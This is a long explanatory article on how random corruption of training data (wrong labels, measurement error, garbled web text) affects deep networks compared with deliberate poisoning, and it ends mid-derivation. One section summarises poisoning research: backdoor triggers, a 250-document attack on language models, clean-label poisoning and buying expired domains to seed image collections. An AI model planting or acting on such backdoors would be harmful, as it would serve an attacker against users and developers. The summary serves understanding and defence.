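# Random corruption of deep learning training data, compared with deliberate attacks

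## Random corruption, deliberate attacks and the models used to describe them

Random corruption of training data consists of flaws in a machine-learning model's training examples that nobody designed to harm the model, such as a photograph with the wrong label, readings from a drifting sensor, or a medical data set that happens to include patients from only one hospital. In data poisoning, someone deliberately inserts or alters training examples to change what the trained model does. In both cases, the corruption rate, written ε, is the fraction of training samples that are corrupted, so ε = 0.05 means one sample in twenty.

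Two research traditions deal with corrupted data. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, seeks estimates that stay close to the truth when some observations are bad, for whatever reason. Adversarial machine learning is part of computer security and assumes an attacker with a goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explicitly excludes design flaws that make a system inaccurate without an attack.

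### Training by minimising average loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters, often millions of them or more. It takes an input x, such as an image or a patient's record, and returns a prediction g(x). In supervised training the developer has n examples, each an input xᵢ paired with the answer yᵢ that the network ought to give, and a loss L, which is a penalty for a wrong prediction. Training means looking for the parameters θ that make the average penalty as small as possible:

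minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ L(g_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The risk is the average loss over all the cases the network might be given. Nobody can compute that, so training minimises the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over the training examples.

At each step of training, the computer takes a batch of examples and works out, for each one, which small change to the parameters would lower its loss. It averages these changes, moves the parameters a little in the averaged direction, and repeats with the next batch. Under the usual losses, an example that the network gets badly wrong affects the average more than one it gets nearly right.

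A single wrong entry can greatly change an average. For example, the temperatures 36.6, 36.8, 36.9, 37.0 and 37.2 °C from a hospital ward have an average of 36.9 °C. If a nurse leaves out the decimal point in the last one, it is recorded as 372 and the average rises to 103.9 °C, far from all five entries. The median, the middle value when the entries are in order, is still 36.9 °C.

This carries over to training because the single number that minimises the average squared loss over a set of values is their average. A network that could only give one answer, trained on those five entries with squared loss, would answer 103.9. At the sensible answer of 36.9, the four good entries together contribute a loss of 0.11 and the typing error contributes about 112,000, so training lowers the total by moving the answer towards the mistyped value.

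For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. Suppose a network is given an image of a cat and assigns a probability of 99% to "cat" and 0.1% to "dog". If the label is correct, the loss is 0.01. If the image is mislabelled "dog", the loss is 6.9, nearly 700 times as much.

A single outlier can move the plain average arbitrarily far (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). This toy case overstates what one typing error would do to a large network, which can often fit one odd example while barely changing its predictions elsewhere. But the objective is the same, and a network that fits the example has still learned the error. Many robust methods start from the contrast between mean and median, including median-of-means, which averages within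 blocks of data and takes the median of the block averages.

### Where random corruption comes from

Huang and Lederer (2021), in *DeepMoM*, a paper on training networks with flawed data, name three sources of what they call "random" corruption.

Measurement error means that the recorded value differs from the true one. For example, a kitchen scale that nobody has set to zero might add 15 grams to every reading. Unreliable sources supply wrong information, as when an app copies a shop's opening hours from a web page that the owner abandoned years ago. Convenience sampling means collecting the data that are easy to get instead of sampling the target population by design. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (Friedrich, Antes and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example of an online questionnaire, which collects answers only from people who visit the page and take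 the time to respond.

Convenience sampling is corruption in a slightly looser sense of the word. Every answer in the questionnaire may be true, but some people are missing from the sample, so there is no bad record to find and delete. Recruiting more people in the same way does not fix this. Friedrich and colleagues cite the Apple Heart Study, which tested whether a watch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The study had more than 400,000 participants, but their average age was 41, and the condition occurs almost exclusively in people over 65.

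All three sources are common in deep learning because the data usually exist before the research question does. In a designed experiment or survey, researchers fix the question first, then decide what to measure, on whom and how. They assign treatments at random, or draw respondents so that the sample resembles the population. Machine learning mostly uses what Friedrich and colleagues call secondary data, which someone collected for another purpose, such as accounting. They mention a study that predicted medical events like hospitalisation from billing records. Such records are good evidence of what a clinic charged for, but they may not be good evidence of what the patient had, because nobody designed them to record that.

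Deep learning's need for data makes this problem worse. Deep networks need less hand-crafting of their inputs than older methods did, but they need more data, as the survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The survey describes many real data sets as small, dirty, biased and even poisoned. Collecting a large new data set to order is often too expensive, so developers have to trade size against quality, as *Help the machine to help you* (2025) describes. The cheap way to build a large data set is to pool existing sources, but each source has its own instruments, labelling habits and gaps. Checking the pooled data by hand is then nearly impossible because there is so much of it, as Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024) note in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*.

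Huang and Lederer consider random corruption "arguably much more common" than intentional corruption, which is plausible, though they give no count. They also say it has been studied far less, but the evidence for this is mixed. Attacks have received a great deal of attention, with the NIST taxonomy reporting more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. However, researchers have also studied wrong labels for years, and Huang and Lederer cite several methods from that work.

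### "Random" means untargeted

Corruption is random if nobody aimed it at the model. Its errors need not cancel as the data grow, unlike the random errors in a first statistics course, which scatter in both directions. If 5% of a hospital's thermometer readings come out 5 degrees too high, the average of all readings is 0.25 degrees too high, whether there are a hundred readings or a million. More readings make the average more precise but don't remove this error.

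Huang and Lederer's own simulations confirm this. They generate data from a known network, then corrupt a share ε of the outputs by replacing the usual noise with values spread evenly between three and five times the largest true output (in absolute size). These errors are all positive and average four times that output, so the average error over the whole data set is about a fifth of the largest true output at ε = 0.05 and equal to it at ε = 0.25, the highest rate they try. In two other set-ups, with heavy-tailed noise on all outputs and with disturbed inputs, the errors are both positive and negative. The paper therefore uses "random" to describe both errors that cancel and errors that cannot, and a method that handles one kind may fail on the other.

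### Poisoning and attacks at test time

A data poisoner works before or during training. In the NIST taxonomy, the attacker controls part of the training data and either inserts samples or modifies existing ones. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the attacker as manipulating the data so that ordinary training serves the attacker's objective. The developer correctly minimises the usual sum of losses over the training examples, some of which the attacker has supplied or altered.

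Attackers poison training data for different purposes. Some want to make the model worse overall, and some want wrong answers on a few chosen inputs with no visible change elsewhere. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choice in response to a trigger, such as a small mark in an image or a rare phrase in a text. One such attack on language models used 250 planted documents. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the inputs but leaves the correct labels in place, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack.

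Attackers can gain access to training data by buying expired web domains, because large image collections often consist of lists of web addresses. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work showing that a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M this way, or 40,000 of its 400 million images.

In an attack at test time, the attacker changes the input to a trained model that is already in use and leaves the training data alone. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign might cause a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. Security researchers call this evasion, and they call the altered input an adversarial example. The attack can work even if the training data is clean, so cleaning the data or using a robust method to average over it does not address the attack directly.

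In the literature, "adversarial attack" very often means evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. Huang and Lederer contrast random corruption with adversarial attacks and their "mean-spirited opponent", but much of the work they cite concerns evasion. Their contrast therefore varies both whether anyone intends harm and whether the harm enters before or after training. Poisoning is the fairer comparison for random corruption, since both enter through the training set.

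Some newer models for tabular data are trained in advance and receive labelled examples with each query, from which they infer the pattern. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies an attacker who corrupts those examples. The corrupted examples play the same role as corrupted training data, but the attack is not training-time poisoning because the model's parameters never change.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) shows in a small experiment how differently random corruption and a deliberate attack behave at equal rates. Khan and Abusaqer trained three classical classifiers (no deep networks) on 8,000 images from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. For the random corruption, they picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. For the attack,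 they took images at the same rates, stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner and relabelled them all as class 0.

At 20% random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression on the digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. With the stamped square at the same rate, logistic regression kept 89.8% accuracy on clean images, so a developer looking at that figure would have seen no problem. But when the square appeared on test images of other classes, the model assigned 98.8% of them to class 0. The random forest assigned all of them to class 0, even though random wrong labels had barely affected it.

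Khan and Abusaqer count both conditions as attacks, but a careless annotator could also produce uniformly random wrong labels, and the data would not show whether an attacker or an annotator had made them. In the terms used above, their first condition therefore simulates random corruption. Although the experiment used only one random seed, simple models and poisoning rates far above what an attacker on the open web could hope to achieve, the two patterns differed clearly. The undirected errors visibly lowered accuracy, while the directed errors left it nearly intact.

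### Four models of contamination

Statisticians have to state how the data may be corrupted before they can prove anything about a method. The four models below are ordered from mildest to harshest. They differ in who, if anyone, chooses the samples to corrupt and in what that person knows when choosing.

| Model | Who picks the spoiled samples | What that person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails | Nobody; the extreme values are genuine | Not applicable |
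| Huber contamination | Chance, independently for each sample | The designer of the bad distribution may know the clean distribution and the method in use, but has not seen the sample |
| Informative samples plus arbitrary outliers | Nobody who has looked at the values | Whoever writes the outliers may have read every informative sample |
| Strong contamination | An adversary | The whole clean sample, the true distribution and the method in use |

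One example can illustrate all of them. A hospital records 1,000 temperatures, 50 of them fevers, and wants to know the average temperature and the share of patients with fever.

In the heavy-tailed model, every reading is a true reading from one distribution, so the model doesn't use ε. Extreme values occur often enough to make the ordinary average unreliable. Insurance claims behave this way, unlike temperatures, because a single flood can cost more than a year of broken windows. Throwing out the flood as an error would bias the answer, since it is part of what the insurer wants to know about. Cherapanamjeri and Lee describe the model as a relaxation of assumptions. The analyst assumes only that a few summary quantities, such as the variance, are finite, rather than that the data follow a bell curve.

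In Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each sample comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from a second, fixed distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Q can be any distribution. The number of bad samples is random, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) stresses. At ε = 0.05, the hospital should expect 50 bad readings in 1,000 and would usually get between 36 and 64. The model suits a stock of thermometers in which some units are faulty and nurses pick them up at random, but not a ward where one device fails and spoils a whole morning's readings, because it assumes that bad samples arise independently.

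The next model drops that restriction. It divides the n samples into a set I of informative samples and a set O of outliers, with εn samples in O, and assumes nothing about O. The outliers may be copies of each other, or chosen by someone who has studied the informative samples. Huang and Lederer adopt this division and say that the source of the corruption is irrelevant to it. The model's protection comes from its assumption about I. The informative samples must still be independent draws from the clean distribution, as de Juan and Mazuelas (2025) explain in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*. This amounts to assuming that the good samples replaced by outliers were lost at random. If 50 of the hospital's readings are replaced with nonsense in this way, two or three of them will have been fevers, and about 47 fevers will remain in the file.

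Under strong contamination, that protection disappears. The adversary first looks at all 1,000 clean readings, then replaces any 50 with whatever values seem most harmful. If it replaces the 50 fevers with ordinary temperatures, the file looks exactly like one from a hospital with no feverish patients, and no method of analysis can tell the two apart. Diakonikolas and Kane use a similar construction to show that estimation under this model is impossible without some assumption about the clean distribution. Learning theorists call the model nasty noise, and many papers call it adversarial contamination.

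The adversary in this model has two powers that Huber's adversary lacks: it can see the samples before acting, and it can remove good points as well as add bad ones (*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, 2024). An adversary can have one power without the other. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) call an adversary oblivious if it must choose the corruption before the sample is drawn, and adaptive if it can choose afterwards. An oblivious adversary that can remove points can change the clean distribution, as long as the changed and original distributions differ on at most a share ε of the probability. For example, it could decide in advance that every fever will be recorded as 36.9, which would remove the fevers from the hospital's data without the adversary seeing any readings.

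The mild models do not cover every accident, and the harsh one is stronger than some attacks require. Convenience sampling removes good samples selectively. If a hospital sends feverish patients to a separate building and then trains a model on the main building's records, those patients are missing from the data just as if an adversary had deleted them. Neither Huber's model nor the division into I and O allows for such a loss. An attacker who plants pages on the web can add samples but usually cannot delete other people's, and seldom sees the final training set. That attacker is weaker, in the formal sense, than strong contamination assumes.

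## Wrong labels and noisy measurements: the CIFAR images relabelled by people

Researchers studying label noise, meaning wrong labels in training data, need a possibly wrong label for each image to train on and a correct one to check against. They usually get both by taking a clean data set and having a computer flip some of its labels at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) instead paid people to label images that already had trusted labels, and kept their mistakes.

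The images come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, such as shrew, streetcar and pine tree. The original labels come from image searches, and students checked the results class by class. Wei and colleagues treat these labels as correct.

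### How people relabelled the images

For the ten-class version, called CIFAR-10N, 747 people labelled images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task paid three cents for labelling ten images within two minutes. The average worker took 47 seconds, or less than five seconds per image. The researchers blocked people who submitted obvious patterns, such as the same answer every time, but never rejected anyone for being wrong.

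Wei and colleagues built several versions of the data set from the labels that three workers gave each training image. The three "Random" versions each use one worker's label per image and have 17.2% to 18.1% wrong labels. The "Aggregate" version uses the majority label, or a random pick if all three workers disagree, and has 9.0% wrong labels. The "Worst" version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, and has 40.2% wrong labels. Building the Worst version requires knowing the correct labels, so a real project would not end up with it by accident.

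All three workers gave the same label for 60.3% of the images and the correct label for 59.8%, so their unanimous labels were wrong less than 1% of the time.

CIFAR-100N, the hundred-class version, has one worker's label per image. Workers saw enlarged images, chose one of 20 groups and then picked a class within it. They got the class wrong for 40.2% of images and the group wrong for 25.6%. Some of these mistakes are debatable. For example, a photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

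### How human mistakes differ from synthetic flips

Label noise is uniform if every wrong class is equally likely, class-dependent if the probability of each wrong class depends on the true class, and instance-dependent if it also depends on the individual image.

The workers made some mistakes much more often than others. In CIFAR-10N, trucks and automobiles were by far the most common confusion, at roughly 25% to 30%. In CIFAR-100N, about a fifth of the snakes and worms got each other's label. The label "man" appeared at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has 500 images.

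Labels can be flipped synthetically at the same rates at which people mistake each class for each other class, but the images within a class are then chosen at random, unlike in human labelling. Wei and colleagues tested the difference by dividing each class into five clusters of similar-looking images. The clusters of a class all had nearly the same pattern of mistakes when the flips were synthetic, but the patterns differed when people had labelled the images. For CIFAR-10N, a statistical test gave a probability of about 10⁻³⁶ that so large a difference would arise by chance. In CIFAR-100N, only about half of the classes showed a significant difference when tested individually.

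They then trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on each kind of wrong label. They used ordinary cross-entropy training with no protection against noise, and measured accuracy on the original test labels.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human mistakes | Test accuracy, synthetic flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | treated as 0% | 92.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
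| CIFAR-10N Random 1 | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original | treated as 0% | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

In the Aggregate version of CIFAR-10N, human mistakes lower accuracy by about 5 points and synthetic flips lower it by less than 1. The two sets of labels have the same expected error rate and the same confusions between classes, so the difference comes from which images are mislabelled. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 1.2 points, about as large as the variation between training runs, so the evidence that human mistakes do more harm than synthetic ones is strong for CIFAR-10 but weak for CIFAR-100. Methods designed for noisy labels recover much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10N.

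Human labelling mistakes are also harder to find than random ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses a trained model to give each label a suspicion score. When the errors were uniform random flips, a randomly chosen wrong label scored higher than a randomly chosen right one in about 99% of comparisons. On CIFAR-100N, where people made the errors, the figure was 91%.

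### How much label noise leaves the right answer on top

Networks can tolerate a surprising amount of uniform noise, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose there are c classes and each label is wrong with probability ε, with all wrong classes equally likely. Among many similar pictures of cats, a share 1 − ε will have the label "cat", and each of the other c − 1 labels will have a share of ε/(c − 1). "Cat" remains the most common label as long as

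1 − ε > ε/(c − 1)

Multiplying both sides by c − 1 and collecting the terms in ε gives

ε < (c − 1)/c

The limit is 90% wrong labels with ten classes and 99% with a hundred. At ε = 0.4 with ten classes, 60% of the cat images keep the correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels is applied to only 4.4% of them.

The most common label matters because cross-entropy, averaged over many similar images, is lowest when the network's probabilities match each label's share. The trained network would therefore assign 60% to "cat" and 4.4% to each other class. It would be less confident than a network trained on clean labels, but its top answer would be the same. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a version of this for networks that converge to the true label probabilities as the data grow. With noise below the limit of (c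 − 1)/c, such networks approach the best possible accuracy without any countermeasure. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't predict a network's accuracy with 50,000 images.

The limit is much lower if the mistakes all go to one class. If every wrongly labelled truck is called an automobile, a share 1 − ε of trucks have the right label and a share ε have the label "automobile", so the right label is the most common only if ε is below one half, however many classes there are. At ε = 0.6 with ten classes, uniform noise would leave "truck" as the most common label, with 40% against 6.7% for each of the others. With one-way flips, 60% of trucks are labelled "automobile", and more data of the same kind would only make the network more confident in the wrong label.

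In general, the correct label has to be more common than any single wrong label. Some classes in CIFAR-100N don't meet this condition. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers gave one particular wrong label more often than the correct one.

Instance-dependent noise can cause failures even when the error rate for the whole class looks safe. Suppose that 20% of trucks are labelled "automobile". If every truck had the same one-in-five chance of being mislabelled, "truck" would still be by far the most common label for every kind of truck image. But if people always mislabel the same fifth of trucks, perhaps those photographed from the front, none of those images has the correct label, although the error rate for the class is still 20%. This is a likely reason why human mistakes did more damage than synthetic flips on CIFAR-10.

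### Why networks still suffer: memorisation

The calculation above assumes that the network learns how often each label occurs among many similar images. In practice, each image usually comes with one label, and a large network can fit that label exactly, even when it is wrong.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained a network with 1.6 million parameters. It reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones.

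They also tried intermediate levels, replacing each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p. Since the random class is sometimes the correct one, the true label remains the most common for every p below 1, so with unlimited data accuracy should not fall. But test error rose steadily with p, while the networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level.

A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept all the correctly labelled examples and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every clean one, so only about 11 labels in 101 were correct. A small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels per clean label, a much deeper network reached 85%.

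Both results are compatible with the calculation. On MNIST, about 89% of the labels were wrong, just under the limit of 90%. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one, and then fell.

The two experiments differ mainly in how many correct labels remain. If a developer has 50,000 images and 80% of the labels are wrong, only 10,000 correct labels are left, and that loss itself harms the model. Rolnick and colleagues held the number of clean labels fixed and concluded that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones. Even so, more noise meant that more clean labels were needed. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels for each, but about 10,000 with fifty for each, so the training set had to grow from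 22,000 examples to 510,000.

Rolnick and colleagues' design also makes memorisation harder, because they mostly created the noise by repeating the same images with different labels. A network cannot fit a hundred conflicting labels for one picture, so the best it can do is learn how often each label occurs. They found essentially the same accuracy when they used new images for the noisy examples on a subset of MNIST, but they did not run this check on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A hospital with a fixed archive of scans is closer to the situation Zhang and colleagues tested, while a company that can keep collecting images from the web is closer to the one Rolnick and colleagues tested.

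According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), a 2017 study by Arpit and others found that networks learn simple patterns from correctly labelled data before they fit the wrong labels. Many methods for noisy labels depend on this order, treating examples with a low loss early in training as probably correct. Low loss is a less reliable sign when the wrong labels come from people. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised wrong human labels more readily than synthetic ones, and the researchers attribute this to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images.

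Memorisation remains a problem for ordinary training. In experiments with uniform flips on CIFAR-10, *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) again found near-perfect accuracy on the corrupted training labels and lower accuracy on clean test images as the noise increased. However, a network that has memorised wrong labels may also have learned the right rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. With 80% label noise, fitting the wrong labels suppressed the correct rule in the networks' output, but Liu and Lu extracted it from inside the networks and got near-perfect test accuracy. The networks memorised noisy labels faster than they learned the clean data, so the usual order of learning does not hold for every task. The extraction relied on the mathematical structure of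 modular arithmetic, and a more general method worked less well.

### Errors in the inputs

Errors in the inputs, such as noisy measurements, have a different effect from errors in the answers. Suppose an ice-cream seller wants to predict sales from the day's temperature, using a thermometer that sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low but is correct on average. These errors make the relationship between temperature and sales look weaker than it is, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

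Unusually high readings tend to come from days when the thermometer read too high. Those days were on average less hot than the thermometer showed, so the seller sold less ice cream than the readings would suggest. The reverse is true of unusually low readings, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one.

Suppose that the true relationship is a straight line with slope β. The true temperature x has variance V_signal, a measure of how much it varies from day to day. The reading is w = x + u, where the error u has an average of zero, a variance of V_noise and no connection to the temperature or to anything else that affects sales. Minimising squared loss gives a slope equal to the covariance of readings and sales divided by the variance of the readings. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which remains β · V_signal, but it does add to the variance, so

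fitted slope = β · V_signal / (V_signal + V_noise)

With a true slope of 1, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fitted slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. More days of data bring the estimate closer to 0.8 rather than 1. If the thermometer were perfect and the seller made random errors in recording sales, the slope would be right on average and become more precise with more data.

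Averaging two independent readings per day halves the noise variance to 0.125 and raises the slope to 0.89. If the seller knows the noise variance, they can instead correct the fitted slope by dividing it by 0.8.

Whether attenuation matters depends on how the slope is used. For predicting sales from the same thermometer, 0.8 is the best slope, because it allows for the errors in future readings. But if the seller buys an accurate thermometer and keeps the old slope, the prediction for a day 2 units hotter than average will be 1.6 units of extra sales instead of 2. A neural network trained with squared loss is affected similarly. For each recorded input, it learns the average answer over the true inputs that could have produced that reading, which flattens sharp peaks and steps in the relationship.

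Finding and removing outliers does not solve this, since nearly every reading is slightly wrong and there is no clean majority to rely on.

### Wrong labels in test sets

The experiments above measured accuracy against test labels assumed to be correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked that assumption for ten widely used data sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest data sets, where they reviewed only a sample. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers confirmed it.

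"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten datasets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The rate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.85% for CIFAR-100. If the training labels of CIFAR-100 have a similar error rate, some of the labels counted as mistakes in CIFAR-100N are cases where the worker was right and the official label was wrong.

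For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set, estimates vary with the method:

- Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 5.8% of the images. After experts found that 16% of a sample of unflagged images also had label problems, they put the total closer to 20%.
- Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports 11.1% based on the complete relabelling in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), and 15.7% based on an earlier one.

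Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. In more than half of the problems the experts found in unflagged images, the picture showed both the labelled object and an object from another class. Guo counts such labels as correct. Other images fit none of the 1,000 classes, so no label is right. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled images from 625 of the classes and puts the share of such images at about 5%.

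Wrong test labels lower models' scores, and they can reverse a ranking when one model has learned to repeat the mistakes, because its score falls less. For example, say 100 of the 1,000 images in a test set have wrong labels. Model A correctly classifies 95% of both the well-labelled and the mislabelled images, 950 in total, but only the 855 well-labelled ones count towards its score. Model B correctly classifies 837 of the 900 well-labelled images and 60 of the 100 mislabelled ones, 897 in total. It repeats the wrong label on the other 40, which are counted as correct, so its score is 837 + 40 = 877. Model B therefore scores 87.7% against Model A's 85.5%, although it is less accurate.

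Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in real models. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but the ranking nearly reversed on the images that had a wrong label and a clear correction. On these images, the large network NASNet fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

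This comparison may be biased. Northcutt and colleagues used ResNet-50 to propose corrected labels for ImageNet, which workers then accepted or rejected. The subset therefore favours models that give the same answers as ResNet-50, which may help explain why ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the top two places. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger networks cope better with random label flips, but larger networks may still be worse at ignoring systematic mistakes, since those form a pattern that a network can learn.

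Recent audits confirm that the effect of label errors on rankings varies widely. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), correcting part of a test of database queries moved 16 AI systems by an average of five places, and some by nine. After *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture, some of the best-ranked models dropped to the bottom. But when Guo rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that earlier models had failed on, the ten best models moved by at most two places. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) found 191 errors, confirmed by another language model, among 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers that people had ranked. Repairing the errors raised a model's score by only 0.7 points.

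The risk is greatest when the leading models have similar scores. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned document pages, are wrong. Successive versions of one leading model differ by 0.2 to 0.8 points. A model that scores 98.8% must be repeating most of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages also have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can be marked correct on some of them by recalling the training page.

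A model that agrees with unusually many of a benchmark's wrong labels may have trained on the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes one such model, which rates chatbot answers. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit had detected, compared with 38% for similar models.

Wrong labels are also more common among the images that seem hardest to classify. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and found 1,892 images where every classifier disagreed with the label. Of those that relabelling could clearly settle, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Developers who build a harder test by keeping only the images that current models fail on will therefore tend to keep the mislabelled ones.

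## Unreliable sources: garbled text in language-model training data

Language models learn largely from text collected by crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Some of this text is meaningless, although nobody wrote it to harm a model.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The actual next token is the label, and the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the text. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

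### How meaningless text gets into web corpora

*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) names three causes of garbled text: decoding errors, websites' defences against crawlers, and the huge number of unmaintained websites. A decoding error occurs when a program reads a page's bytes with the wrong character table. This might turn "café" into "cafÃ©" in French, but it can make a page in Russian or Chinese entirely unreadable. A site that blocks crawlers may send them different content from what a human visitor would see, and an abandoned site may serve broken pages for years.

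Some strings look random even when they are not corrupted. Software change logs, for example, contain many hash codes such as 4f2a9c1e0d, which identify versions of files.

Ru and colleagues report a considerable amount of nonsense in the Chinese text behind the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, even though developers filter their corpora and a page of pure gibberish should be easy to recognise. One reason is that checking every page thoroughly takes too much computing power at the scale of the web. Another is that filters miss some noise and remove some good text, as Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. For example, a filter might score each page by how well a small language model predicts it. Gibberish scores badly, but so might a dictionary of a rare dialect, and a filter strict enough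 to remove all the gibberish would also remove some of these dictionaries.

### Random tokens barely raise the loss

To measure the effect of the garbled text that remains, Ru and colleagues trained copies of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their clean data came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages containing 8 billion tokens. To this they added sequences of tokens drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They made around 100 of those tokens more frequent, because real gibberish also repeats some tokens. The random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The researchers measured each model's loss on clean text that was not in its training data.

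The loss rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. For a model with a loss of 3, a 1% increase brings the loss to 3.03 and raises perplexity by about 3%. Part of the rise in loss occurs because a model whose training data is one-fifth gibberish is trained on less clean text in the same number of steps. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text. Longer training continued to lower the loss at every noise level.

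Wrong labels did far more damage than garbled text in the CIFAR experiments, where human mistakes in 9% of the labels reduced accuracy by about 5 points. The two measures are not directly comparable, but there is good reason to expect a difference. A mislabelled photograph of a truck looks like other photographs of trucks, so the wrong label competes with the right ones. Gibberish follows other gibberish, and Ru and colleagues assume that no opening passage occurs in both the clean text and the noise, so a model can in principle learn to predict one without changing its predictions for the other.

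A model has limited capacity, so learning the noise might still cost it something. Ru and colleagues describe this as an exchange. Suppose a model trained on clean text gives the right next token a typical probability of p_c in clean text and p_n in gibberish. It can give up a small amount δ of the first to gain δ/r on the second, where r is a large number because random tokens are so hard to predict. With a share ε of noise, the average training loss becomes

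−(1 − ε) · log(p_c − δ) − ε · log(p_n + δ/r)

For a very small δ, the first term rises by (1 − ε)δ/p_c and the second falls by εδ/(r · p_n). The exchange doesn't pay as long as the rise is at least as large as the fall, which means

ε ≤ r · p_n / (p_c + r · p_n)

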